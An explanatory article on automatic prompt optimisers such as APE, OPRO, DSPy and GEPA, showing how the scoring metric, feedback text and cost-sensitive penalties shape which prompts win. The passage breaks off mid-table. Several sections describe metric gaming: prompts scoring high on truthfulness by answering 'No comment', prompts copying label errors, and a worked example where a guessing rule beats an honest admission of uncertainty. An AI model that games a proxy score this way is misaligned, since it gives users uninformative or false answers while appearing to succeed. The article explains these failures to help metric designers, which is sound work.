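# How the scoring metric shapes what an automatic prompt optimiser learns

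## Prompt optimisers, metrics and the objective they define

A prompt is the text that tells a language model what to do. It consists of an instruction, often with a few worked examples, followed by the input that needs an answer. An automatic prompt optimiser is a program that proposes new versions of a prompt, tries each one on a set of examples, scores the outputs with a metric (a function that gives each output a number) and keeps the versions with the best average score. The model that carries out the task is called the task model, and its weights, the numbers set by training, do not change.

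### Why wording matters

Prompt optimisers exist because rewording a request can change the answer. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports an example using PaLM 2-L, a Google model from that year, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Accuracy was 71.8% when the answer started with "Let's think step by step.", 60.5% with "Let's solve the problem together.", and 49.4% with a combination of the two, "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step."

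Part of the effect that researchers measured in those years came from the scoring. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, ran seven models under 12 prompt templates per benchmark. On a multiple-choice science test, they scored answers by comparing the probabilities that the model gave to each option. The accuracy of Google's small open model Gemma 2 ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. The standard deviation fell to 0.005 when they switched to an LLM judge, a second language model that decides whether an answer matches the reference in meaning. On mathematics problems, a rule-based checker that simplified expressions before comparing them was about as stable as the judge.

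Some of the sensitivity is real. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, looked at individual examples instead of averages in four models from two families, and found that one phrasing was rarely the best or the worst for every example. The pairing of a phrasing with a particular example accounted for 54% of the per-example variability on average, and for more than 70% on some tasks. So a prompt with a better average may well have fixed some examples and broken others, which the average will not show. Wording is also only one factor. Others listed in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) include the choice and order of the worked examples and the definition of the labels.

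### From APE to GEPA

People used to write prompts by hand and revise them after looking at the failures. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) introduced APE, a program that automates this work as a search. APE prompts a language model with pairs of inputs and outputs to propose instructions that could have produced them. It scores each instruction on a random subset of the training examples, discards the weak ones and returns the best. The resulting instructions matched or beat human-written ones on all 24 small language tasks.

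APE used its score to select prompts but gave the model that proposed them no information about what had gone wrong. *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023) introduced ProTeGi, in which a language model writes a criticism of the current prompt based on a few errors, and a further call edits the prompt to address the criticism. OPRO (Yang and colleagues) gives the proposing model a list of earlier prompts with their scores, ordered from worst to best, and instructs it to write one that would score higher. The best prompt it found for PaLM 2-L on GSM8K was "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step.", which scored 80.2%.

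These methods tuned one prompt at a time. *DSPy* (Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues, 2023) extended tuning to whole pipelines of model calls. The programmer declares each step's inputs and outputs and supplies some training inputs and a metric, and a compiler tunes the pipeline to maximise that metric. The metric can be a simple exact match or a program that itself calls language models. *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) introduced MIPRO, which searches over instructions and worked examples together and uses a statistical model to predict which combinations are worth testing. MIPRO beat the baselines on five of seven pipelines.

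The current generation of prompt optimisers is reflective. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) introduced GEPA, in which a reflection model reads the record of what the task model did, along with feedback text (a written diagnosis that the metric can return with its score), and rewrites the prompt accordingly. Across six tasks, GEPA beat GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that changes the model's weights, by 6% on average, and needed up to 35 times fewer rollouts (scored runs on one example). The prompts grow a lot. One started as "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." and ended as a full page of guidance on writing search queries, including a tip about the population of the Madeira archipelago that looks very much like a leftover from a training question.

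Newer optimisers have not reliably outperformed older ones. *From Errors to Rules* (Cui, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these methods on eight text-classification benchmarks, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the task model. MIPRO's successor averaged 85.7%, GEPA 85.4% and the paper's own method, ERGO, 85.6%. A prompt with 20 varied worked examples and no iterative optimisation also averaged 85.6%. Only APE was significantly worse, at 82.2%. The methods differed mainly in which tasks they did best on. The comparison covers only classification.

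### The objective

All these programs attack versions of one problem, which Agrawal and colleagues write out in full. Their general form allows the weights to change as well; for a prompt optimiser, which leaves them alone, it comes down to this:

Π* = arg max over Π of E[ μ( Φ(x; Π, Θ), m ) ], where (x, m) comes from T, with at most B rollouts

In the formula, x is one input, such as a question or the abstract of a paper. The information the scorer has about that input is m, which could be a reference answer, a marking rubric or a set of unit tests. Φ is the system, which consists of one or more model calls and the code that connects them. Π stands for the system's prompts and Θ for its weights, so Φ(x; Π, Θ) is the system's output for x with those prompts and weights.

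The metric μ : Y × M → [0, 1] takes an output and the matching reference data m and returns a number from 0 to 1. Y is the set of possible outputs, and M is the set of possible reference data. If x asks for the capital of France and m is "Paris", a strict exact-match metric returns 1 for "Paris" and 0 for "The capital is Paris."

T is the task distribution, the hypothetical supply of cases from which the examples come, and E is the expectation, the average score over that whole supply. "Arg max over Π" gives the prompts with the highest average, which Π* denotes. B limits the number of rollouts, since each takes time and money.

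Nobody can compute that expectation, because nobody has every possible case. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues instead seek the program that maximises the average of μ over a finite training set. OPRO's runs on GSM8K used 3.5% of the training problems, or about 260.

The formula has no term for the intended task, which is what the people running the optimiser want done. They specify it beforehand, through the cases they collect, the reference answers they attach and the metric they write. After that, the search uses only the scores. The expected score is a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that stands in for the real aim. The formula ranks two prompts with the same expected score as equal, even if the person who ordered the search would find one of them unacceptable.

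### Counting hits and misses

Many tasks in this field require a yes-or-no answer, and a small table of counts, called a confusion matrix, explains most of the usual measures for them. Susnjak (2026), in *A Reproducible Optimisation Protocol for Calibrating Prompt-Based Large Language Model Workflows*, applied GEPA to the screening stage of a systematic review, where someone decides from titles and abstracts which papers to read in full. Before any optimisation, a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, screened 1,076 records for a review of research on software defects. Susnjak reports rates averaged over five runs, which correspond to roughly the following counts, rounded to whole records.

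| | Model includes | Model excludes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 599 true positives | 69 false negatives | 668 |
| Irrelevant | 159 false positives | 249 true negatives | 408 |
| Total | 758 | 318 | 1,076 |

A false negative is a relevant paper that the model missed, and a false positive is an irrelevant one that it included. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that were right, 848 of 1,076, or 0.788. Recall is the share of relevant papers that the model included, 599 of 668, or 0.897. Precision is the share of the papers it included that were relevant, 599 of 758, or 0.790. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 0.840, and it drops sharply if either is low. Its formula leaves out true negatives, the irrelevant papers that the model excluded.

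Prevalence, the share of cases that are truly positive, is 0.621 in this dataset (668 of 1,076). A rule that includes every record without reading any would get perfect recall, a precision of 0.621 and an F1 of 0.766. An F1 of 0.840 is only 0.074 above that baseline.

Classification F1 does not fit GEPA's formula, which averages a score for each output, because precision and recall are defined over a set of decisions rather than a single yes or no. (The F1 used in question-answering research does fit, because it measures the word overlap between one answer and its reference.) Pryzant and colleagues could use classification F1 as their target because ProTeGi scores a prompt on a batch of data at once. For a per-example metric to reflect misses and false alarms, it has to give each kind of decision its own score.

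### Training, validation and held-out examples

Prompt optimisation needs separate examples for training, validation and testing. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) follows this standard division. The optimiser revises the prompt in response to failures on the training examples, then uses the validation examples to choose between revisions. The test set, or held-out set, is used only to measure the final prompt. Susnjak used 59 examples for training and 59 for validation, and held out 1,076 for testing.

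The winning prompt's validation score is a biased estimate of its quality. It is the highest of many noisy scores, so some of its lead is probably luck, and fresh examples are needed to measure how much. Two early papers used the test set to choose prompts as well as to measure them, which inflates the reported scores. Pryzant and colleagues report the best test F1 among the prompts that remain at the end of a run, and Yang and colleagues list the instruction with the highest test accuracy for each pairing of models. The inflation is probably small for Yang and colleagues, who had 1,319 test problems, and larger for Pryzant and colleagues, who had 150 test examples per task.

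### Three gaps between the score and the task

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It is usually credited to the economist Charles Goodhart. With prompt optimisers, it helps to identify where the measure fails to reflect the task, because the remedy depends on where this happens.

Sometimes the metric omits a quality that useful answers need. Zhou and colleagues used APE to search for instructions that maximised the share of true answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, with a trained model as the judge of truth. Some of the instructions APE found scored very high on truthfulness by producing answers such as "No comment", which is never false but tells the reader nothing. Held-out examples do not reveal this kind of failure, because the same metric scores them. The ten of 200 candidates that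 did best on the 100 training questions also did well on the other 717. The researchers found the problem because they also measured informativeness.

In other cases the metric or its labels are wrong. The rigid scoring that Hua and colleagues examined marked valid answers as errors. Cui and colleagues found 162 test items, 4.6% of the total, on which three optimisers gave the same answer in all five repetitions and were marked wrong. On inspection, most of these were clear annotation mistakes, and a prompt that reproduced them would have scored higher. A milder problem is that labels can follow odd conventions. One benchmark classifies questions about companies under "human beings", and ERGO inferred the rule from a single error and used it to correct its answers to more than 25 test questions. That is the right behaviour for someone who wants the benchmark's categories, but it made the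 prompt worse for someone who wants the ordinary meaning of the words.

Scores can also mislead because the sample is too small. In the setting that Cui and colleagues tested, DSPy's optimiser picks candidates by their scores on batches of 35 examples, so one answer changes a score by almost three percentage points. Those scores were up to 14 points higher than test accuracy. More examples would help with this problem, but not with an omission or a systematic labelling error, which a bigger dataset would repeat.

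Even a prompt that wins fairly may do worse than its rivals under a different model or metric. APE searched for a better opening line for reasoning problems and found a longer variant of "Let's think step by step.", which raised accuracy on GSM8K from 40.7% to 43.0% with the OpenAI model that Zhou and colleagues used. When Yang and colleagues tested the longer line on PaLM 2-L, it scored 58.8%, 13 points below the original. Changing the metric can also remove a prompt's advantage. Susnjak warns DSPy users that an optimiser finds a prompt that maximises the declared metric, not one that is universally good.

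## How the score steers a reflective optimiser

GEPA (Genetic-Pareto) uses its metric in two ways. It uses the numerical score to choose which prompts to keep. The feedback text influences what the reflection model writes next, but not whether GEPA keeps the result.

### The loop

Agrawal and colleagues set out the algorithm, which runs as follows.

1. GEPA takes two sets of examples. The feedback set supplies the cases that the reflection model reads about, and the selection set is only for scoring. GEPA runs the starting prompt on the whole selection set and records the metric's number for each case.
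2. It picks a parent, which is the prompt to revise, from the pool of prompts it has kept. The choice depends on the recorded numbers. If the system has several prompts, GEPA revises one at a time, in rotation.
3. It draws a minibatch, a small random batch of cases, from the feedback set and runs the parent on it. The paper's experiments used three cases.
4. A feedback function, which extends the metric, returns a number and a text for each case. The text might contain a compiler's error message, the parts of a rubric that the output failed, or a human grader's explanation.
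5. The reflection model reads the current prompt, the record of the run, the numbers and the texts, and writes a new prompt.
6. GEPA runs the new prompt on the same three cases. Unless the average number goes up, GEPA discards it. This is the minibatch gate.
7. If the new prompt passes, GEPA adds it to the pool and scores it on the whole selection set.
8. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average on the selection set.

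The feedback text and the score both affect what the reflection model writes, but only the score determines which prompts can become parents, which rewrites pass the gate and which prompt GEPA returns.

The numeric score can also prevent a rewrite. By default, the DSPy version of GEPA skips reflection when the parent has a perfect score on the whole minibatch. *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) treats these minibatches as wasted rollouts, which they are if the metric is good. If the metric gives full marks too easily, skipping reflection also means that the reflection model never reads about the flaws in those outputs.

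The metric can return only a number, in which case DSPy adds a sentence stating the score, and the reflection model has to work out the rest from the record of the run. In a system with several model calls, the metric can return different text for each call, but the score must be the same for all of them, and DSPy warns the user if it changes.

The reflection model also follows GEPA's standard reflection prompt, which instructs it to find all the "niche and domain specific factual information" in the cases and put it in the new prompt, along with any strategy that seems to generalise. These instructions probably explain why the prompts get so long and why one of them includes a detail about Madeira's population.

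### One iteration by hand

Suppose a company wants an assistant to answer customers' questions from a product manual. The metric scores a reply 1 if it matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. The starting prompt is "Answer the question from the manual."

The minibatch has three questions. The manual answers the first and the third, and the assistant gets both right. The second is whether the filter can go in the dishwasher, which the manual doesn't mention. The assistant guesses yes, but the reference answer is no. The scores are 1, 0 and 1, an average of 0.67.

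The metric's designer doesn't want the assistant to guess, so the feedback text for the second question says, "The manual does not cover this. Tell the customer that you are not sure." The reflection model then adds a rule about admitting uncertainty. On the rerun, the assistant gets the first and third questions right again and replies to the second that it isn't sure. That reply doesn't match the reference answer, so it scores 0. The average is still 0.67, so GEPA discards the prompt.

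On a later attempt, the reflection model writes a different rule, "If the manual does not mention something, answer no," which is the opposite of what the designer's text recommended. The prompt now scores 1, 1 and 1 and passes the gate.

Next, suppose the selection set has four questions, and the manual answers only the first. The true answers to the other three are no, yes and no. The table includes the cautious prompt to show how it would have done if it had passed the gate.

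| Prompt | Question 1 (in the manual) | Question 2 (true answer no) | Question 3 (true answer yes) | Question 4 (true answer no) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt, which guesses yes | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Rewrite that answers no | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Rewrite that admits uncertainty | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

If the budget ran out here, GEPA would return the prompt that makes the model answer no. The cautious prompt would rank last, below the company's original prompt.

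Better feedback text would not change this. The metric has to give enough credit for caution. If "I'm not sure" earns a credit c when the manual is silent, and a guess is right with probability p, caution wins on average only if c is greater than p. Answering "no" is right for two of the three uncovered questions in the selection set. A credit of 0.5 would therefore get the cautious prompt through the gate, with an average of 0.83 on the minibatch, but the prompt would still lose on the selection set, 0.625 to 0.75. With a credit of 0.7, it would win there with an average of 0.775. Metrics for screening papers involve the same kind of calculation, with misses and false alarms in place of guesses.

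Written feedback can still affect the prompt when it conflicts with the score. A cautious rule prompted by the feedback can survive if it lowers the score only slightly and the same rewrite raises the score in some other way. But the rule then survives by chance, and a later rewrite can remove it without lowering the score.

### What the Pareto front protects

An optimiser that always revises its best prompt tends to get stuck, because it can use its whole budget on small variations of one idea. GEPA avoids this by finding the prompts with the highest score on each selection case. It then drops any prompt if another does at least as well on every case and better on at least one. The remaining prompts form the Pareto front. GEPA picks the next prompt to revise from them at random, with each prompt's probability proportional to the number of cases on which it has the top score, ties included.

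In the example, the starting prompt has the top score on two questions and the prompt that answers no has the top score on three, so their chances of becoming the next parent are 2/5 and 3/5. GEPA may well go back to the starting prompt, even though its average score is lower.

A log in DSPy's *Tutorial* on GEPA shows this on PUPA, a task in which a small trusted model has to get help from a larger external one without passing on the user's private details. The first rewrite raised the minibatch total from 2 out of 3 to 3 out of 3, and the validation average from 79.8% to 84.3%. The original prompt still scored higher on 27 of the 225 validation cases, so it stayed on the Pareto front. Taking the better of the two prompts for each case would have given an average of 90.0%. Some of those 27 differences may be noise, since language models both did the task and scored it.

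Agrawal and colleagues compared sampling from the front with simpler ways of choosing a parent, on four tasks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model. Sampling from the front improved on the untuned prompts by 12.4 points on average. Always revising the best prompt gained 6.1 points, and beam search, which keeps the top few prompts, gained 5.1. On IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, always revising the best prompt scored lower than no optimisation (30.4 against 36.9).

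The front preserves variety across cases. A prompt that is the only one to handle some unusual kind of question stays available as a parent, even if its average score is poor. But the same metric scores every case, so the front does not preserve a quality that the metric doesn't measure. The cautious prompt in the example never has the top score alone on any question, and both of the others dominate it. GEPA would drop it from the front even if it had passed the gate, and adding more questions of the same kind would not change that. To keep it, the designer would have to score caution separately and use a front over several objectives, which is a different technique.

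The variety also disappears at the end, when GEPA returns the prompt with the best average score. That average can mislead. *Asking for What Was Never Requested* (2026) reports a GEPA run whose apparent gain of 87% almost vanished on fresh tasks. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) replaces the fixed loop with a reasoning model, which ran the search itself and chose the final prompt by looking at the whole history of the run instead of by top score.

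### What the feedback text adds

The feedback text helps most when it contains facts that the task model needs and can't get elsewhere. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Lineage Is Memory*, tested this on Banking77, a set of bank customers' questions that the model has to sort into categories. They used 12 categories and left the category names out of the starting prompt, so the names appeared only in the feedback on errors. GEPA reached an accuracy of 0.664, compared with 0.372 for a simpler loop that always edits the best prompt so far.

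The difference came largely from the instructions to the model that writes the prompts. Yang and Shi added one sentence to the simpler loop that instructs this model, as GEPA's reflection prompt does, to copy facts from the feedback into the prompt. Accuracy rose to 0.856, using 43% as many tokens as GEPA typically does. On a task about translation errors, where the starting prompt already listed all the labels, the same sentence lowered accuracy by 0.061.

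More detailed feedback isn't always better. *Adaptive Text Anonymization* (2026) compared GEPA runs that used different kinds of feedback to learn to remove identifying details from text. With simple score-based feedback, the result rose quickly and levelled off at about 0.62. Rich written feedback alone reached about the same level more slowly. Switching from simple to rich feedback partway through reached about 0.70. In a second comparison, rich feedback alone finished at about 0.56, well below the 0.69 of simple feedback alone. This may be because a small budget runs out before the reflection model has used all the detail.

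A metric can be designed so that its text and number can't conflict. *Object Aligner* (Drchal, 2026) does this for outputs in JSON, a common format for structured data. It matches each part of an output to a reference answer, then uses the matches both to compute a score and to list suggested repairs, ranked by how much each would add to the score. The reflection model therefore gets advice that will raise the number if the task model can follow it. As a metric for GEPA, this score helped or made no difference on every dataset that Drchal tried. The reference answers can still be wrong or incomplete, though, and Drchal notes that no search can optimise for quality that its reward doesn't measure.

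### Results, and what each metric measured

Agrawal and colleagues evaluated GEPA on six tasks, each with its own metric. The table shows test scores for Qwen3 8B. GRPO is the reinforcement-learning method, and MIPROv2 is the successor to MIPRO.

| Task | What earns a high score | Untuned | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Right answers to questions that need several documents | 42.33 | 43.33 | 55.33 | 62.33 |
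| HoVer | Finding all the documents needed to check a claim | 35.33 | 38.67 | 47.33 | 52.33 |
| IFBench | Meeting explicit constraints on the reply | 36.90 | 35.88 | 36.22 | 38.61 |
| PUPA | Good replies without leaks of private details | 80.82 | 86.66 | 81.55 | 91.85 |
| AIME-2025 | Right answers to competition mathematics | 27.33 | 38.00 | 20.00 | 32.00 |
| LiveBench-Math | Right answers to mathematics problems | 48.70 | 51.26 | 46.60 | 51.95 |
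| Average | | 45.23 | 48.91 | 47.84 | 54.85 |

GEPA's average lead over GRPO comes mostly from HotpotQA and HoVer. Its largest lead is on HotpotQA, which the paper's abstract gives as 20% and the table as 19 points. The claim of up to 35 times fewer rollouts comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts and GRPO used 24,000. GRPO scored 6 points higher than GEPA on AIME-2025. GRPO was restricted to LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, but a run on HoVer that trained all the weights left a similar gap.

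GEPA's average lead over MIPROv2 was 7 points with Qwen3 8B and about 6.5 with GPT-4.1 mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI. The abstract's figure of more than 10% is true of the best tasks, such as AIME-2025, where the lead was 12 points.

Prompts that GEPA optimised with one model also helped another. Those optimised with Qwen3 8B, used unchanged, raised GPT-4.1 mini's average by 9 points, compared with 12 points for prompts optimised with GPT-4.1 mini itself. Much of their content must therefore have been about the tasks and their scoring. But that content did not always carry over to new demands. On the IFBench test, which uses kinds of constraint absent from the training data, GEPA gained less than 2 points with Qwen3 8B.

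On most of these tasks, the text feedback breaks down what the score measures. For HoVer, it lists the documents the system found and missed, and for IFBench, the constraints the reply met and failed. The results are good evidence that such feedback works, but they are little help in judging cases where the text recommends something the metric doesn't reward.

PUPA is the most interesting case, because its score combines two aims. The trusted model rewrites the user's query without the private details, sends it to the external model, and uses the response to write the final reply. The DSPy tutorial defines the score as

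score = (quality + (1 − leakage)) / 2

Quality is 1 if an LLM judge finds the reply at least as good as a reference reply, or if the judge's verdict depends on the order of the two replies. Otherwise it is 0. Leakage is the share of the user's listed private details that reached the external model, as counted by an LLM.

A good reply that leaks every private detail and a useless reply that leaks nothing both score 0.5. In the tutorial's log, 57 of the 225 validation cases scored exactly 0.5 after the rewrite, and the score alone doesn't show which failure occurred. The feedback text does, because it lists the two parts separately. But the gate and the final choice use only the sum, so a complete leak lowers the score exactly as much as a bad reply, though many users would not weight the two equally.

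The starting prompt in Agrawal and colleagues' PUPA run had two sentences and scored 82.26. The later prompts they print run to several pages, become progressively stricter, and reach scores of 94 or more. The last one includes advice for handling requests for a biography of a specific person: remove the name, and ask the external model for a four-paragraph summary about "a notable individual". This protects the privacy half of the score, but it also prevents the external model from supplying any facts about the person. That loss affects the score only if the judge finds the final reply worse than the reference.

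The optimiser searches for prompts that raise the score, whatever the score measures, so it also works when the goal is inverted. Agrawal and colleagues used it to search for prompts that make a model perform worse.

### Whether the search needs to be this complex

Chang and Chen (2026), in *Naive Prompt Optimization*, argue that most of GEPA's machinery is unnecessary. Their method, NPO, keeps a single prompt, with no pool or Pareto front. A teacher model, which serves as the reflection model, repeatedly revises the prompt using feedback from the rollouts. NPO matched or beat GEPA with fewer rollouts, and its advantage grew with stronger teachers. Chang and Chen conclude that good reasoning by the teacher can partly replace an elaborate search, but they call the results preliminary. In interactive games, NPO was only broadly competitive with GEPA, and GRPO did better than prompt optimisation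 on some tasks.

The conclusion seems to conflict with the test in which sampling from the front gained twice as much as always revising the best prompt, but both could be right. That test used Qwen3 8B, and a weak model may need the variety that a front provides, while a strong one can recover from a dead end without it.

Yang and Shi's 1,750 runs also support simple methods. Editing the best prompt so far, instead of going back to the starting prompt each time, raised accuracy by 0.238 on average over seven tasks. With this in place, showing the model a summary of all its failures sped up the early rounds but made little difference by the end. Most of their tasks hide rules that the optimiser has to discover one after another, which favours methods that build on earlier edits. They also found that reflection used between 2% and 15% of GEPA's tokens, and that scoring prompts for the gate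 and on the selection set used the rest.

*Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026) compares GEPA with a simpler control method that, like APE, proposes prompts from examples and keeps the best. The control uses no feedback text and doesn't derive new prompts from earlier ones. With GPT-4.1 mini on GEPA's six tasks, both methods averaged 61.14, but the control used 55% fewer rollouts. GEPA scored higher on HotpotQA (65.00 against 59.00) and LiveBench-Math (64.21 against 59.52), where knowing which step failed may help. The control scored higher on IFBench, HoVer and PUPA.

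On PUPA, the control scored 94.09 with a 742-character prompt for removing private details. GEPA scored 90.10 with a 6,074-character prompt full of exceptions it had picked up from particular training cases. These are single runs, so the smaller differences may not mean much. *SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) also found no overall winner among three search strategies of increasing complexity on three benchmarks.

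Chen's result suggests that generating several reasonable prompts and keeping the one with the highest score is enough to get much of the gain on these tasks, without written feedback or a clever choice of parent. This makes the definition of the score matter more than the choice of optimiser.

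## Unequal penalties for misses and false alarms

In screening for a systematic review, wrongly including a paper wastes some of a reader's time, but wrongly excluding a relevant one may remove it from the review for good, usually without anyone finding out. Plain accuracy counts either mistake as one error, whereas the metric that Susnjak used with GEPA scores them differently.

| The paper is | The model decides to | Score |
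|---|---|---|
| Relevant | Include | 1 |
| Irrelevant | Exclude | 1 |
| Relevant | Exclude (false negative) | 0 |
| Irrelevant | Include (false positive) | c = 0.4 |

An unusable label also scores 0, and a correct label without a proper justification loses part of its score. Susnjak chose 0.4 to demonstrate the method and does not recommend it as a default for other reviews.

The scoring favours false alarms over misses only weakly, even though a false alarm gets nearly half marks and a miss gets none.

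### The rule behind the scores

Suppose that after reading an abstract, a screener thinks the paper is relevant with probability p. Including it earns 1 if it is relevant and c if it isn't. Excluding it earns 0 if it is relevant and 1 if it isn't. The average scores are

- include: p + (1 − p)c
- exclude: 1 − p

Including is at least as good when p + (1 − p)c ≥ 1 − p. Collecting the terms in p gives p(2 − c) ≥ 1 − c, so the best policy is

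include if p ≥ (1 − c) / (2 − c)

With c = 0.4, the threshold is 0.6 / 1.6 = 0.375. Under this metric, a perfect screener would include any paper with at least a 37.5% chance of being relevant, while plain accuracy would put the bar at 50%. (This derivation is this reference's own calculation from the published scores, and so is the arithmetic on degenerate policies below.)

This reasoning is standard in cost-sensitive decision theory. Elkan (2001) states in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that the right prediction is the one with the lowest expected cost, given the probability of each class. It can therefore be right to treat a paper as relevant when it probably isn't. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) writes the threshold as the cost of a false positive divided by the sum of the two error costs. In Susnjak's metric, a miss loses 1 point relative to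 a correct decision and a false alarm loses 1 − c, which gives the same formula.

*Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2023) points out that only the ratio of the two penalties matters, because doubling both leaves every decision unchanged. Here the penalty for a miss is 1 / (1 − c) times the penalty for a false alarm, so at c = 0.4 a miss is 1.67 times as bad. A reviewer who thinks a miss is ten times as bad needs c = 0.9.

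| c | A miss is this many times as bad as a false alarm | Include if the chance of relevance is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.500 |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 0.444 |
| 0.4 | 1.67 | 0.375 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.286 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.091 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.010 |

The scale is easy to misjudge because most of the interesting preferences lie near the top. Raising c from 0.4 to 0.6 changes the ratio from 1.67 to 2.5, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 changes the ratio from 10 to 100. c must also stay below 1. Elkan's reasonableness condition requires a wrong label to be penalised more than the right one, but at c = 1 false alarms carry no penalty, so the best policy is to include every paper, whatever it contains.

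In some applications, false alarms are worse than misses. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes detectors for malicious requests, which would annoy many people if they often flagged ordinary ones. Its error measure gives a weight of 50 to the rate of false alarms on ordinary benign prompts, 5 to the rate of missed attacks, and 2 to the rate of false alarms on benign prompts that are hard to tell from attacks. A metric like Susnjak's could do the equivalent by giving partial credit to misses and none to false alarms.

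The Gemini detectors produce a number, and the researchers use the weighted error to choose the cut-off. A prompted model that answers "include" or "exclude" has no cut-off to move. The value 0.375 describes the decisions that would score best, but it appears nowhere in Susnjak's system, and a prompt can only approximate those decisions in words, with advice such as "include if in doubt". Getting a probability from the model would help only if the probability were accurate. According to *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022), the formula gives the best decisions when the classifier is calibrated, meaning that about 40% of the papers it rates at 40% are relevant.

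### Policies that ignore the papers

A degenerate policy is a useful test of a metric, because any prompt worth having should beat it. On the 668 relevant and 408 irrelevant papers in Susnjak's test set, "include everything" scores

(668 + 408c) / 1,076, which is 0.773 at c = 0.4.

The unoptimised model, with 599 true positives, 249 true negatives and 159 false positives, scores

(599 + 249 + 159c) / 1,076, which is 0.847 at c = 0.4.

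The model scores about 0.075 higher than a rule that ignores the papers' content, and the lead shrinks as c rises. Including every paper would recover the 69 that the model missed, gaining 1 point each, but would also turn 249 correct exclusions into false alarms, losing 1 − c points each. Including everything therefore scores higher than the model when 69 > 249(1 − c), or when c is above about 0.72.

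A reviewer who sets c = 0.9 to express a ratio of ten to one has therefore chosen a metric that scores "include everything" above the model's decisions, by 0.962 to 0.921. That ranking is reasonable if a miss really is ten times as bad as a false alarm, because 69 of the 318 papers that the model excluded (22%) were relevant, which makes all 318 worth reading. But an optimiser working with this metric could gain 0.04 just by writing a prompt that lets nearly everything through, and a reviewer can do that without a language model.

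When relevant papers are rare, the opposite policy becomes the problem. Take 1,000 papers, of which 50 are relevant, a prevalence of 5%. "Exclude everything" scores 0.95. Now take a decent screener with a recall of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80 (specificity is the share of irrelevant papers that it correctly excludes). It finds 45 of the 50, correctly excludes 760 and raises 190 false alarms, so it scores

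(45 + 760 + 0.4 × 190) / 1,000 = 0.881.

This screener would cut the reading from 1,000 papers to 235 and miss only five relevant ones. The metric still ranks it below "exclude everything", a rule that finds no relevant papers. The screener scores higher only when 45 is more than 190(1 − c), which requires c to be above about 0.76.

| Policy | 62.1% relevant, c = 0.4 | 62.1% relevant, c = 0.9 | 5% relevant, c = 0.4 | 5% relevant, c = 0.9 |
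|---|---|---|---|---|
| Include everything | 0.773 | 0.962 | 0.430 | 0.905 |
| Exclude everything | 0.379 | 0.379 | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| Screener that reads the papers | 0.847 | 0.921 | 0.881 | 0.976 |

The threshold also explains which degenerate policy scores better. Someone who hasn't read a paper can only go by the prevalence, so "include everything" beats "exclude everything" when the prevalence is above the threshold. At c = 0.4 the threshold is 37.5%, so including everything is better at a prevalence of 62.1% and excluding everything is better at 5%.

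No single value of c works in both settings. In Susnjak's dataset the model beats both degenerate policies if c is below 0.72. At 5% prevalence, the example screener beats both only if c is between 0.76 and 0.993. Copying a value from one review to another can make a degenerate policy score higher than the screener.

Susnjak's dataset has an unusually high share of relevant papers for this kind of work. *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* (2024) used 23 medical reviews from the Cochrane database. One, on blood sugar control in people with diabetes having surgery, started with 3,693 search results and ended with 23 studies, or 0.6%. More papers than that must have passed the abstract stage, but if only 0.6% of papers were relevant, the same decent screener would beat "exclude everything" only if a miss counted at least 35 times as much as a false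 alarm.

The designer can also change the prevalence by choosing which examples the optimiser works with. Elkan proves that this is equivalent to changing the penalty. If a method aims for plain accuracy, multiplying the number of negative examples by t / (1 − t) makes it behave as if its threshold were t. For the screening metric, that factor is 1 − c, so discarding 40% of the irrelevant papers and scoring by plain accuracy would reward the same decisions as scoring the full set with c = 0.4.

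This makes it easy to apply the asymmetry twice by accident. Suppose a designer builds a balanced set from a collection with 5% relevant papers, then scores with c = 0.4. Balancing alone makes each miss count 19 times as much as a false alarm, in terms of the original collection. The partial credit raises that ratio to about 32. Susnjak avoided this by keeping the prevalence at roughly 0.621 in every split.

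### What GEPA did with the asymmetric score

The 1,194 papers in Susnjak's experiment come from one of the 24 reviews in the SESR-Eval benchmark. The inclusion criteria were fixed, and GEPA could rewrite only the instructions around them. GPT-5 mini was the reflection model for Qwen-2.5-7B and received eight cases at a time.

Susnjak varied only the budget (2, 6, 12 or 24 full evaluations) and ran each budget with five random seeds, each giving a different split of the papers. The baseline is the same program before optimisation. Utility is the average label score at c = 0.4, without the deductions for bad justifications. The table gives means and standard deviations over the five seeds.

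| | Recall | Precision | Share of papers included | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.896 ± 0.006 | 0.791 ± 0.003 | 0.704 ± 0.005 | 0.847 ± 0.004 |
| Budget 2 | 0.938 ± 0.033 | 0.762 ± 0.052 | 0.768 ± 0.075 | 0.850 ± 0.017 |
| Budget 6 | 0.907 ± 0.050 | 0.792 ± 0.072 | 0.719 ± 0.105 | 0.849 ± 0.016 |
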